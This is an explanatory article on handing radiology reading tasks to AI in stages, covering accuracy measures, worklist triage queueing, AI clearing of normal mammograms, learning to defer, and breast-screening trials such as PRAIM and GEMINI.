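# Staged delegation of radiology reading to AI

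## How a scan is read today and what could be handed to AI

Radiologists are doctors who read X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans to find and monitor disease. They write a report, which another doctor then acts on. Machine-learning software can now do parts of that reading. It takes an image and returns a score, a mark on the picture, the name of an abnormality or, in newer systems, a draft report. Staged delegation means handing these reading tasks to AI one at a time, each only after there is evidence for that task. Most of the evidence so far comes from breast screening and chest X-rays, and radiologists read those two kinds of image under quite different arrangements.

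### From the request to the signed report

*The diagnostic radiology life cycle guidance* (2025), from the Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for radiologists, divides an imaging episode into the stages before, during and after image acquisition. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides it into nine stages that include billing, scheduling and follow-up. It finds that AI research concentrates on image analysis and reporting and mostly neglects the other stages.

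A general practitioner (GP) might request a chest X-ray for a patient with a persistent cough. The request gives a reason and, ideally, a question, such as whether the patient has pneumonia or could have cancer. Someone in the radiology department may vet the request, checking that the test suits the question. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) counted about 172,000 chest X-rays that GPs requested directly in March 2026, with a median of three days between request and test. A radiographer positions the patient, takes the image and marks the examination as complete in the radiology information system, the department's administrative database. The image goes to a separate archive, the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where radiologists view it.

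The examination then joins a worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a reader. Radiologists sort this queue by the type of scan, the referrer's specialty and stated urgency, where the patient is, and how long the scan has waited. A radiologist on call reads the CT and MRI scans from the emergency department and the wards first, so the patient with the cough waits.

In departments that use AI, the software usually runs at about this point. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a workflow in which the radiographer's "exam completed" entry triggers the AI analysis, and the scan moves to the worklist once the result is back. The worklist has extra fields for AI findings, such as a fracture or a lung nodule, and for alerts about urgent ones, such as bleeding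 in the brain.

Reading a scan starts with detection, which means noticing that something is there, such as a small white spot in the upper right lung. The next step is characterisation, which means using the spot's size, edges and density to work out whether it is an old scar, an infection, a tumour or only two ribs crossing. Then the radiologist looks for earlier scans. If the spot was there four years ago at the same size, cancer is much less likely. If it is new, the patient probably needs a CT. These are separate skills in theory, though an experienced radiologist tends to use them all at once.

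The report's conclusion has to answer the GP's question. The Royal College of Radiologists, in its draft reporting standards, asks reporters to address implied as well as stated questions, review organs the request did not mention, and judge whether the image is good enough to support a diagnosis. A useful report offers a tentative diagnosis, plausible alternatives and advice on next steps, which often depends on local services. Clinical integration means relating image findings to the patient's history, earlier scans, the question asked and the next step in care.

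The last step is communication. The radiologist signs the report and it goes to the GP. An urgent finding calls for an alert, and a suspected cancer may go to a multidisciplinary meeting, where radiologists discuss the case with other specialists. For GP-requested chest X-rays in March 2026, the median time from test to report was two days, and NHS England recorded same-day reports for a third. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' draft, the radiologist holds medicolegal responsibility for the interpretation whether or not AI was used.

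### Screening, diagnosis and double reading

The chest X-ray above is diagnostic imaging. A symptom prompted it, and the reader might find any of dozens of things. Screening programmes invite people without symptoms and look for one disease. Breast screening uses mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and the immediate decision is whether to recall the woman for further tests or leave her until her next invitation.

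Almost all screening scans show no cancer. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that standard reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, or about one in 200, in MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025). Screening is convenient for testing AI because it has a single target, a yes-or-no decision and a very large number of normal images, but these features also make it unrepresentative of radiology as a whole.

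Some programmes use one reader per mammogram. Others use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. The two radiologists may work independently, or the second may see the first's decision, as in the Swedish region where MASAI ran.

Double reading matters for delegation because a programme can replace one of the two radiologists with AI and still have a doctor look at every mammogram. An ordinary diagnostic X-ray generally has one reader, so replacing that reader means that no doctor looks at the image before the report goes out. A good result from replacing one of two readers is therefore weak evidence for replacing the only reader.

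### Why departments want to hand work over

England's health service carried out 50.8 million imaging tests in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's provisional count. These included 23.4 million X-rays, 8.8 million CT scans and 5.0 million MRI scans. The total for March 2026 was 6.1% lower than for March 2025, but the share of organisations included in the count also fell, from 98.7% to 93.0%, so missing returns may account for much of the apparent drop.

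The supply of readers has not kept up with demand. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, complex imaging in England (mainly CT and MRI) grew by 9% between the financial years 2023/24 and 2024/25, while the UK's consultant radiologist workforce grew by 4.3% from 2024 to 2025. Over five years, they grew by an average of 5.9% and 3.9% a year respectively. The College puts the UK shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts that it will reach 40% by 2030 if current trends continue. Hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outside reporting companies, staff overtime and temporary doctors to cover the excess work. More than a million studies in 2024/25 missed the 28-day reporting target.

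The College campaigns for more radiologists, and the size of the "shortfall" depends on how many it thinks safe care requires. The growth rates and spending figures are harder to dispute. The College also says that some of the demand is for scans that do not help the patient, which suggests that demand could be reduced without AI.

AI is already common in these departments but has so far done little to reduce their workload. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments use it in some form, and 58% use it to support image interpretation. Nearly three-quarters of the latter told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload. This is probably partly because a radiologist still reads the scan and now has to check the AI's output as well. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can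 AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort its true detections from its false ones.

So AI saves substantial reading time only if it takes over some of the reading. Even then, the saving is limited because consultants spend only 48% of their time on reporting, according to the census. Most of the rest goes on team meetings, advice to other doctors, teaching and professional development. If AI removed a quarter of all reporting time, it would free about 12% of a consultant's week. Using AI to clear normal X-rays would save less time than the number of scans suggests, since a plain X-ray can take far less time to report than a complex CT.

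### The steps of delegation

The table sets out one possible sequence, with the person or system whose decision stands unless someone intervenes.

| Step | What the AI output changes | Who decides by default |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing in the patient's care; staff compare the output with radiologists' reports | Radiologist, for every scan |
| Worklist ordering | The order in which radiologists read the scans | Radiologist, for every scan |
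| Fewer human readers | How many radiologists read a screening mammogram | One radiologist where there used to be two, for some or all scans |
| Clearing | Whether a radiologist reads the scan at all | AI, for scans it reports as normal; radiologist for the rest |
| Preliminary classification with confirmation | The starting point for the report on an abnormal scan | Radiologist, who accepts, changes or rejects the AI's finding |

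This order is a proposal that no professional body has settled on, and the AI's authority does not increase steadily from one row to the next. Clearing is the only row in which the AI's decision stands without a radiologist looking at the scan, whereas in preliminary classification the radiologist still decides. The argument for clearing first is that "normal or not" is a narrower question than "which abnormality, and how serious", and that normal scans can make up a large part of the volume. The argument for the reverse order is that a radiologist has a chance to correct a wrong label, but nobody looks at a scan that the AI has wrongly cleared.

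*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, an article on Romanian practice, draws the ladder differently, with levels from 0 to 4. AI first serves as an additional tool under full supervision and separates normal scans from abnormal ones only at the next level. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research propose three models instead of a ladder, which the Radiological Society of North America summarises in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. AI can go first, for instance by gathering the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan. The doctor can go first and leave the AI to write the report. Or the department can allocate cases, with some going entirely to AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. According to *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the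 pair favour case allocation. They also expect hospitals to mix the models, so a trauma centre might let AI go first on overnight chest X-rays and put the doctor first when teaching. There is also a broader dispute over how humans and AI should divide the work, and *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) presents three incompatible forecasts.

Actual programmes skip and combine steps too. In the UK census, 58% of departments use AI to support interpretation and only 26% use it to prioritise images, so at least 32% use it for something close to preliminary classification without using it to order the worklist. MASAI used AI scores to send low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two. In a Hungarian screening study that Schiaffino and colleagues describe, AI served as an extra reader after ordinary double reading and picked out mammograms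 that the two radiologists had not recalled, a use that fits no row of the table. This raised the number of cancers found by 5 to 13% but did not reduce anyone's workload. In August 2025 the European Society of Breast Imaging stopped well short of supporting clearing by AI. It regarded every commercial AI tool for breast imaging as an optional aid that the radiologist may overrule without explanation.

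### How to count right and wrong answers

Every claim about these steps relies on a few measures of accuracy, which are easiest to see in a table of counts. In this invented example, 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have breast cancer, and an AI system sorts the mammograms into "flagged" and "normal".

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
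| AI calls the scan normal | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the group who have the disease, here 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whose scans the AI flags, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whose scans the AI marks as normal, here 8,946 of 9,940, also 90%. All three depend on a reference standard, the best available method of determining who had cancer.

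Predictive values start from the AI's answer and measure how often it is correct. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that show disease, here 54 of 1,048, or about 5%. Negative predictive value is the share of scans the AI called normal that are free of disease, here 8,946 of 8,952, or 99.93%.

That last figure is weak evidence that a program can safely clear scans, because a high negative predictive value is easy to achieve when disease is rare. A program that called all 10,000 mammograms normal without analysing them would score 99.4% and miss every cancer. Sensitivity and the number of missed cancers, which is 6 in the original example, are more informative for this purpose.

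The same software's predictive values also change with how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% and the system reads scans from 10,000 patients with symptoms, of whom 2,000 have the disease, it flags 1,800 of those 2,000 and misses 200. It correctly calls 7,200 of the 8,000 patients without the disease normal. Positive predictive value rises to 69%. Negative predictive value falls to 97.3%, so one in every 37 patients with a "normal" result has the disease, compared with about one in 1,500 at screening. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change, because patients with symptoms tend to have more advanced disease and more other conditions.

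A department can usually raise either sensitivity or specificity, while lowering the other, by moving the operating point, the score threshold at which the AI's output changes what happens to a scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft would have AI platforms declare both figures for every abnormality they look for. Suppliers cannot provide the predictive values in the same way, because each department has to work them out from how common the disease is among its own patients.

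## How AI separates normal scans from the rest

A sorting program gives each scan a score, and the department decides what happens to scans on either side of a cut-off. For mammograms, the program is usually a neural network, software that adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, trained one on German screening mammograms in which radiologists had outlined the suspicious areas and biopsies had shown which were cancer. The network takes the four standard views of a woman's breasts and returns a score between 0 and 1. Mammograms that look more like the cancers in its training set score higher.

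An AI's score for a scan is not necessarily a probability, so 0.3 may not mean a 30% chance of cancer. Departments can instead set the operating point by rank, for example at the top 10% of scores. *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up* (Miglioretti, 2026) describes a test of two commercial algorithms on 3,468 past screening examinations from one Californian centre, where radiologists had found 20 cancers. The top 2% of scores contained half of those cancers, and the top 10% contained 75% or 90%, depending on the algorithm. Including the extra five to eight cancers would have meant prioritising five times as many examinations.

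A threshold can also perform differently at a new site. Leibig and colleagues set a threshold so that their program would match the radiologists' 86% sensitivity on one set of mammograms. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the same threshold gave a sensitivity of 84.6%, compared with 87.2% for individual radiologists there.

A department can use the same score to reorder the worklist, reduce the number of readers, clear scans, or do several of these at once. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes a simulation in which low-scoring mammograms skipped the radiologist, those with intermediate scores went to a radiologist, and the highest-scoring led straight to recall. Workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, and any loss of sensitivity was within the study's own margin for an acceptable loss.

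### What counts as normal

"Normal" can mean that a scan shows no cancer, no disease that anyone would act on, or nothing remarkable at all. A mammogram with an obvious harmless cyst is normal in the first two senses but not the third. The first meaning suits breast screening, which looks for one disease, but it would be dangerous for chest X-rays, because a film without cancer may still show pneumonia or a collapsed lung. *AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sorts chest X-rays into "positive" and "negative" only for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), so a film with a large tumour and no oedema would correctly be labelled negative.

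The choice of meaning changes the measured accuracy even when the images and scores stay the same. The usual summary measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive scan scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* gives three sets of AUCs for the two algorithms in Miglioretti's study:

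| What counts as positive | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist recalled the woman | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Screening found a cancer | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Doctors diagnosed a cancer within a year | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The figures are worst for recall because, as Miglioretti explains, the algorithms mainly detect cancer, while radiologists also recall women for harmless findings that look suspicious. A low score therefore doesn't reliably predict that a radiologist would have passed the mammogram. The last row adds five cancers found within a year of a negative screen, which are enough to eliminate the first algorithm's lead.

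If a study counts only cancers found at screening, cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed do not lower the AI's measured sensitivity. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of AI in mammography, found two studies that counted this way, with a cancer prevalence of 0.64% to 0.71%, and four that also included interval cancers, with a prevalence of 0.71% to 1.22%. The definition explains only part of this gap because the women also differed, but a sensitivity of 97% does not mean the same thing in both groups of studies.

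### Reordering the worklist

Reordering scans seems the safest use, since a radiologist still reads every one. Some centres might read the difficult mammograms in the morning, when radiologists are fresh, and the low-scoring ones later, according to AuntMinnie. Usually, though, the aim is to read urgent cases sooner, which makes other patients wait longer.

*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) treats the reading room as a queue, with radiologists as the servers and images as the customers. Moving a scan forward does not make anyone read faster, so the minutes saved for one patient come out of other patients' time. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for several versions of this queue. In the simplest, one radiologist finishes the scan in hand before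 turning to a flagged one, scans arrive at random, and reading times vary around the same average for every type of scan. The average waits are then

$$W_{\text{no AI}}=\frac{\rho S}{1-\rho},\qquad W_{\text{flagged}}=\frac{\rho S}{1-f\rho},\qquad W_{\text{unflagged}}=\frac{\rho S}{(1-f\rho)(1-\rho)}$$

where $S$ is the average reading time, $\rho$ is the share of time the radiologist is busy and $f$ is the share of scans that the AI flags. With an invented reading time of 10 minutes, the waits in minutes are:

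| Radiologist busy | Scans flagged | Everyone, without AI | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| 80% | 10% | 40 | 9 | 43 |
| 90% | 10% | 90 | 10 | 99 |
| 80% | 40% | 40 | 12 | 59 |

In every row, the average wait across all patients is the same with and without AI. Patients whose scans are flagged save a lot of time when the radiologist is busy and very little when the queue is short. If the AI flags few scans, the delay is spread over many other patients, who each wait a few minutes longer. If it flags 40%, the rest wait almost 20 minutes longer.

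The unflagged group includes patients whose urgent condition the AI missed and patients with urgent conditions it wasn't built to find. Mastrianni and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) simulated a queue of brain scans with one radiologist who was busy 80% of the time. The AI flagged blockages of large brain arteries, a cause of stroke, but not subdural haemorrhage, a bleed under the skull. Stroke patients saved the most time when the AI wrongly flagged about a fifth of the scans without a blockage. At that setting, patients with a subdural bleed waited up to 15 minutes longer. Flagging more scans reduced the benefit to stroke patients and increased the delay for patients with a subdural bleed towards 50 minutes.

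Adding a second AI for subdural bleeds removed that delay. But when the simulation also included subarachnoid haemorrhage, another type of brain bleed, with no AI to detect it, those patients moved back in the queue. Buying a tool for one condition can therefore create a reason to buy one for another. Nobody has yet checked the multi-AI simulation against hospital records.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, checked the one-AI version of their queueing model against data from a US academic hospital. They studied patients with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, before and after the hospital began using AI to flag such clots on CT. In working hours, the average time from scan to first report fell from 69 to 47 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 45 to 42 minutes, which could easily be chance.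 Using the hospital's own arrival and reading times, the model predicted savings of 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes at other times, compared with the observed 22 and 3.

The same inputs imply that three radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time during working hours and 64% outside them, which explains most of the contrast. In the model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would have cut the AI's benefit to almost nothing. Differences in workload may also be why earlier studies of similar tools disagreed. The hospital data have a serious flaw. The team had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 examinations because the recorded scan time was later than the report time. The team also measured waits only for patients with clots, so the study cannot show how much time other patients lost.

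### Reading some mammograms while the woman waits

Follow-up after breast screening can take weeks. American centres typically read screening mammograms in batches after the women have gone home, then call some of them back. Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, tested a faster process at a San Francisco hospital where most patients have public insurance or none. They used Mirai, a free program that uses a woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer over the next year, and set a threshold meant to flag the 10% at highest risk. One or two days a week, staff offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if the radiologist wanted more images, a same-day appointment.

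A hundred women accepted, and 94 of them got an immediate reading. The median time to a result was 13 minutes, compared with 192 minutes for flagged women on ordinary days. For those who needed further imaging, the median time until they had completed it was 1.3 hours, compared with about 36 days.

Most of that gain came from having a scanner and staff free the same day, which saved five weeks. Reading the mammogram sooner saved about three hours. Much of the benefit is lost if the AI flags more women than the clinic can see that day, so Chung and colleagues chose their threshold to fit local capacity. It flagged 12.7% of women, slightly more than planned. The threshold in an earlier project, described in *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence* (Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues, 2025), was expected to flag 14% of women but flagged 29% in live use, according to Chung and colleagues.

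Expediting some scans did not noticeably delay results for the women Mirai had not flagged. Their median wait was 166 minutes on expedited days and 153 on ordinary days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The queueing formulas predict a small effect when about one scan in ten is moved up the queue.

Radiologists found six cancers among the 100 expedited women, a rate of 60 per 1,000, compared with 2.3 per 1,000 among unflagged women on the same days. This difference reflects which women Mirai selected and is not evidence that radiologists read more accurately. Across the whole study, Mirai flagged 17 of the 25 cancers found at screening, so the other eight women would have had the ordinary wait even if the service had run every day. The researchers scheduled expedited days around staff availability rather than at random, and six cancers is a small number, but neither problem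 could plausibly explain the difference between a wait of an hour and one of five weeks.

### Fewer readers, or none

In a double-reading programme, a mammogram that AI scores as low risk can go to one radiologist instead of two. RT Medical, a Brazilian imaging site, describes a French study of past mammograms from about 42,400 women in which AI put 77% in the low-risk group. Because the first radiologist still reads everything, total readings would fall from 200 per 100 women to 123, a cut of 38.5%.

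Clearing saves more reading work because no human reads the scans it covers. In an invented example, 100,000 women attend screening and 700 have cancer. AI clears 60% of the mammograms, and 97% of the cancers are among those that radiologists still read.

| | AI clears | Radiologists read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 21 | 679 | 700 |
| No cancer | 59,979 | 39,321 | 99,300 |
| Total | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

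The negative predictive value is 59,979 out of 60,000, or 99.965%. Again, the figure is high mainly because cancer is rare. A department that cleared 60% of its mammograms at random would leave 420 cancers unread, 20 times as many, and still have a negative predictive value of 99.3%. Comparing the number of cancers among the cleared mammograms with the number expected by chance is more useful.

A department that wants fewer than 21 missed cancers can lower the threshold and clear fewer scans. Leibig and colleagues report how much of the workload their program could clear at several settings. The table applies their results from the two outside sites to the 700 cancers above, generously assuming that each setting keeps exactly its target share of cancers.

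| Cancers kept for reading | Scans cleared | Cancers cleared | Cancer rate among the scans added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 7 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 98% | 53.1% | 14 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 97% | 63.0% | 21 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 95% | 73.8% | 35 | 1 in 770 |

The last column matters most when choosing a setting. At 95%, the whole cleared pile contains one cancer in about 2,100 scans, but the rate among the last 10,800 scans added is nearly three times as high.

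The harm from the 21 missed cancers depends on how many a radiologist would have found. In Leibig and colleagues' study, individual radiologists at the outside sites found about 87% of the cancers that two readers found between them. At that rate, one radiologist would have caught about 18 of the 21. That estimate is probably too high, because a faint cancer that gets a low score may well be hard for a person to see too.

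The answer also depends on how the 700 cancers were counted. If double reading found all of them, it found all 21, and clearing those scans loses every one. If the 700 include interval cancers, radiologists had already missed some of the 21, and clearing those women's scans changes nothing for them. The loss could therefore be 21 cancers or only a handful. A paired trial, which applies both ways of reading to the same women, can settle this. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports one with 31,301 participants.

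Clearing also raises the prevalence of cancer in the scans left for radiologists, from 0.7% to 1.7%. A single radiologist who finds 87% of cancers would find 609 by reading all 100,000 mammograms and 591 by reading only the remaining 40,000. To make up the difference, the radiologist would have to find about 90% of the cancers in the remaining scans. That might happen, since prevalence can affect how people read, but a department should not assume it.

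### Letting the software abstain

A program with one threshold has to classify every scan as normal or not, including those it handles badly. Leibig and colleagues proposed an early alternative called decision referral, which uses two thresholds. If a mammogram scores below the lower one, the program fills in a normal report. Otherwise, the radiologist reads it without seeing the program's result. If the score is above the upper threshold and the radiologist calls the mammogram normal, the program shows a warning.

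At the outside sites, the program working alone did worse than a single radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% compared with 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% compared with 93.4%. In the decision-referral simulation, the same program cleared 63% of mammograms, and the combined sensitivity and specificity rose to 89.8% and 94.3%. This was possible because the program was much more accurate on mammograms with very high or very low scores than on those in the middle.

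The extra sensitivity came from the warnings. Clearing alone cannot help a radiologist find more cancers, because it can only replace a radiologist's "suspicious" with "normal". When the researchers combined their most generous clearing threshold with their strictest warning threshold, sensitivity was 86.8%, no better than the radiologist's. A department that adopted clearing without the warnings could not expect higher sensitivity.

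The study has other limitations. It included only cancers that screening had found, so double reading scores 100% by definition, and 89.8% is better than one reader but well short of two. No radiologist used the system. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every prefilled normal report, even when it missed a cancer, and act on every warning, even a false one. For the remaining mammograms, it used decisions that radiologists had recorded while reading the full mix. Vara, a Berlin company that employed several of the authors, funded the work.

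A very low score is also less reassuring if the image is unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues therefore add a second check, which measures features such as brightness and texture and calculates how far the X-ray lies from the average of a reference set, allowing for how those features normally vary together. If an image is further from the average than 95% of the reference images, the system cannot accept the result immediately, whatever the score. It must first test whether slightly altered copies of the image give the same answer, take a vote among four networks, or refer the case to a person with a suggested label. The system reached 95.3% accuracy for oedema, but that figure counts the suggested labels on cases referred to a person. The test set was also balanced between films with and without oedema, unlike a hospital's worklist.

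Both designs look only at how reliable the AI is. If the radiologist is even less reliable on a particular kind of scan, referring it makes matters worse. Learning to defer tries to deal with this by training a second model, a router, on past cases where researchers know the truth, the AI's answer and the radiologist's answer. In a simple version, each choice has a cost:

- Leaving the scan to the AI costs 1 if the AI is wrong and 0 if it is right.
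- Deferring costs 1 if the radiologist is wrong and 0 if he or she is right, plus a fixed charge $\beta$ for the radiologist's time.

The router does best by deferring whenever

$$P(\text{AI wrong}\mid \text{scan}) > P(\text{radiologist wrong}\mid \text{scan}) + \beta$$

Suppose the radiologist would be wrong 3% of the time on a certain kind of scan and $\beta$ is 0.02. The router defers to the radiologist if the AI would be wrong 6% of the time, but leaves the scan to the AI at 4%, even though the radiologist is better. So somebody has to decide how many extra errors are acceptable to save an hour of a radiologist's time. This version also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which no screening programme could accept. With cancer in 0.7% of women, a program that called everyone normal would be wrong only 0.7% of the time, even though it would miss every cancer.

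Researchers have mostly tested learning to defer with simulated doctors. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made both with and without AI help. For 14 possible findings, the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Standard learning to defer, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. It beat both the AI and the radiologists on two larger datasets, but there the researchers had simulated the AI's answers.

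A new version did much better on the real readings. It can also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's suggestion, and it reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of decisions. The router did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, so it seems to have learned which findings suit which reader rather than which films are difficult. This limits its use for clearing normal scans, because such a rule sends the same findings to the radiologist on every film, and a radiologist would still have to open all of them.

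The radiologist in this test was also a composite. Sun and colleagues pooled the answers of different people, who had read different films, because there were too few films to train a router for each person. Radiologists in a real department have different weaknesses, and some are tired or new to the job. Using a router trained on last year's readings means assuming that whoever is on duty tonight will make the same mistakes.

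## Trials of AI clearing mammograms in breast screening

In every live study described here, at least one person read every mammogram, and in most studies two did. The evidence on clearing therefore comes from working out what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring scans. The studies range from one that removed no human reading to one whose strategy would remove nearly two-thirds of it.

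### Two radiologists with AI support

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Germany. Some used a later version of the Vara program that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms, 56.7% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" like the one in the simulation. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong, the program marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

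The warning appeared on 2,233 mammograms in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, recalled 541 women and found cancer in 204. These were about 12% of all the cancers in the group.

The comparison with ordinary double reading is harder to interpret. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the normal tag before choosing. Some used the AI viewer for the mammograms tagged normal, then went back to their old software for the rest, because it could enlarge all four images at once and because notes made in one viewer did not display properly in another at the consensus meeting. A woman counted as part of the AI group if either of her radiologists had used the AI viewer, so that group ended up with a larger share of easy mammograms. The program had tagged 59.4% of the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% of the control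 group.

This should make AI look worse than it is, because the AI group had fewer cancers to find. Before correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of about 8%. Eisemann and colleagues then reweighted the data to give the two groups a similar mix of tags and radiologists. The adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7, or 17.6% more cancers found with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 5.7% to 30.8%. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

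More than half of the 17.6% therefore comes from the correction. The correction is sensible, and when the researchers tested their method on a sham comparison, where the answer should have been zero, they got 0.8%. But the interval around that estimate ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half the size of the reported effect could remain. Radiologists also found fewer grade 3 invasive cancers (the most aggressive grade) in the AI group than in the control group, 0.6 versus 0.8 per 1,000 women, which is odd because better reading should find at least as many. Chance, uneven groups or missed cancers could each explain the difference.

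In PRAIM, AI did not replace any of the radiologists' readings. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal by the AI and 30 seconds on those with no tag or warning. The researchers could not time the control group, so they do not know how much time AI saved overall.

### AI in place of the second reader

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen that combined live and simulated uses of AI. Every woman had ordinary double reading while an AI system called Mia ran in the background. Mia affected a woman's care only if the readers decided against recall and Mia flagged her mammogram, in which case two or three senior readers reviewed it. The senior readers reviewed 1,345 mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in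 addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

The researchers then used the stored AI results to simulate other arrangements. The table compares routine double reading with four of the 17 they assessed.

| How AI is used | Live or simulated | Human readings | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader after double reading | Live | +6% | +11 | +11.3% |
| Second reader when it and the first reader both see no need for recall | Simulated | −37% | No change | −12.2% |
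| Both of the above (the main workflow) | Part live, part simulated | −31% | +11 | −0.8% |
| Second reader whenever it agrees with the first | Simulated | −44% | −1 | −5.8% |

The workload figures are based on one person doing each extra review, but the panels that found the 11 cancers had two or three members. The 31% saving in the main workflow falls to 25% with two people per extra review and 19% with three. By the same calculation, the live part of GEMINI increased human reading by about 12 to 18%.

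Mia also could not read about 10% of the mammograms it received, because they fell outside its intended use. Those women would still need two human readers, so the saving across a whole programme would be smaller than in the table. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot show how people would read if they knew AI was the second reader. They do not yet have data on interval cancers, which need three years of follow-up in the UK.

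In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated replacing the second reader with Google's mammography AI, using past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32%. Cancer detection rose to 10.2 per 1,000, an increase of 18% to 20% depending on the service's arbitration rules.

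No arbitrator reviewed the AI's findings in that simulation. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 readers arbitrate past cases from two London centres, working in pairs and following each centre's usual rules. The analysis covered 45,602 women. After arbitration, the cancer detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 with AI as the second reader and 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity and specificity were non-inferior, so AI could replace the second reader without a material loss of accuracy, but the large gain in detection seen in the simulation disappeared with arbitration.

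The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's correct calls. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader flagged 32% of the women who later developed interval cancers, while two human readers flagged 15%. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%. The arbitrators had some reason to be sceptical, because in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place. In the other 48, it had marked at least one real cancer, and the arbitrators still decided against recall.

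Arbitration also uses up some of the time saved. With AI as the second reader, arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other, which normally arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google system in shadow mode on 9,266 current cases at 12 London sites. At first it flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human readers. The researchers had to change the threshold, which they had set using mammograms from 2016. After the change, the system still flagged 7% of women at one service and 10% at the other.

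HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) attributes a rise from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers detected per 1,000 to using this AI as second reader, but those figures compare the AI alone with the first reader alone. The article also says the work will inform EDITH, a prospective UK trial of several AI tools at 30 sites.

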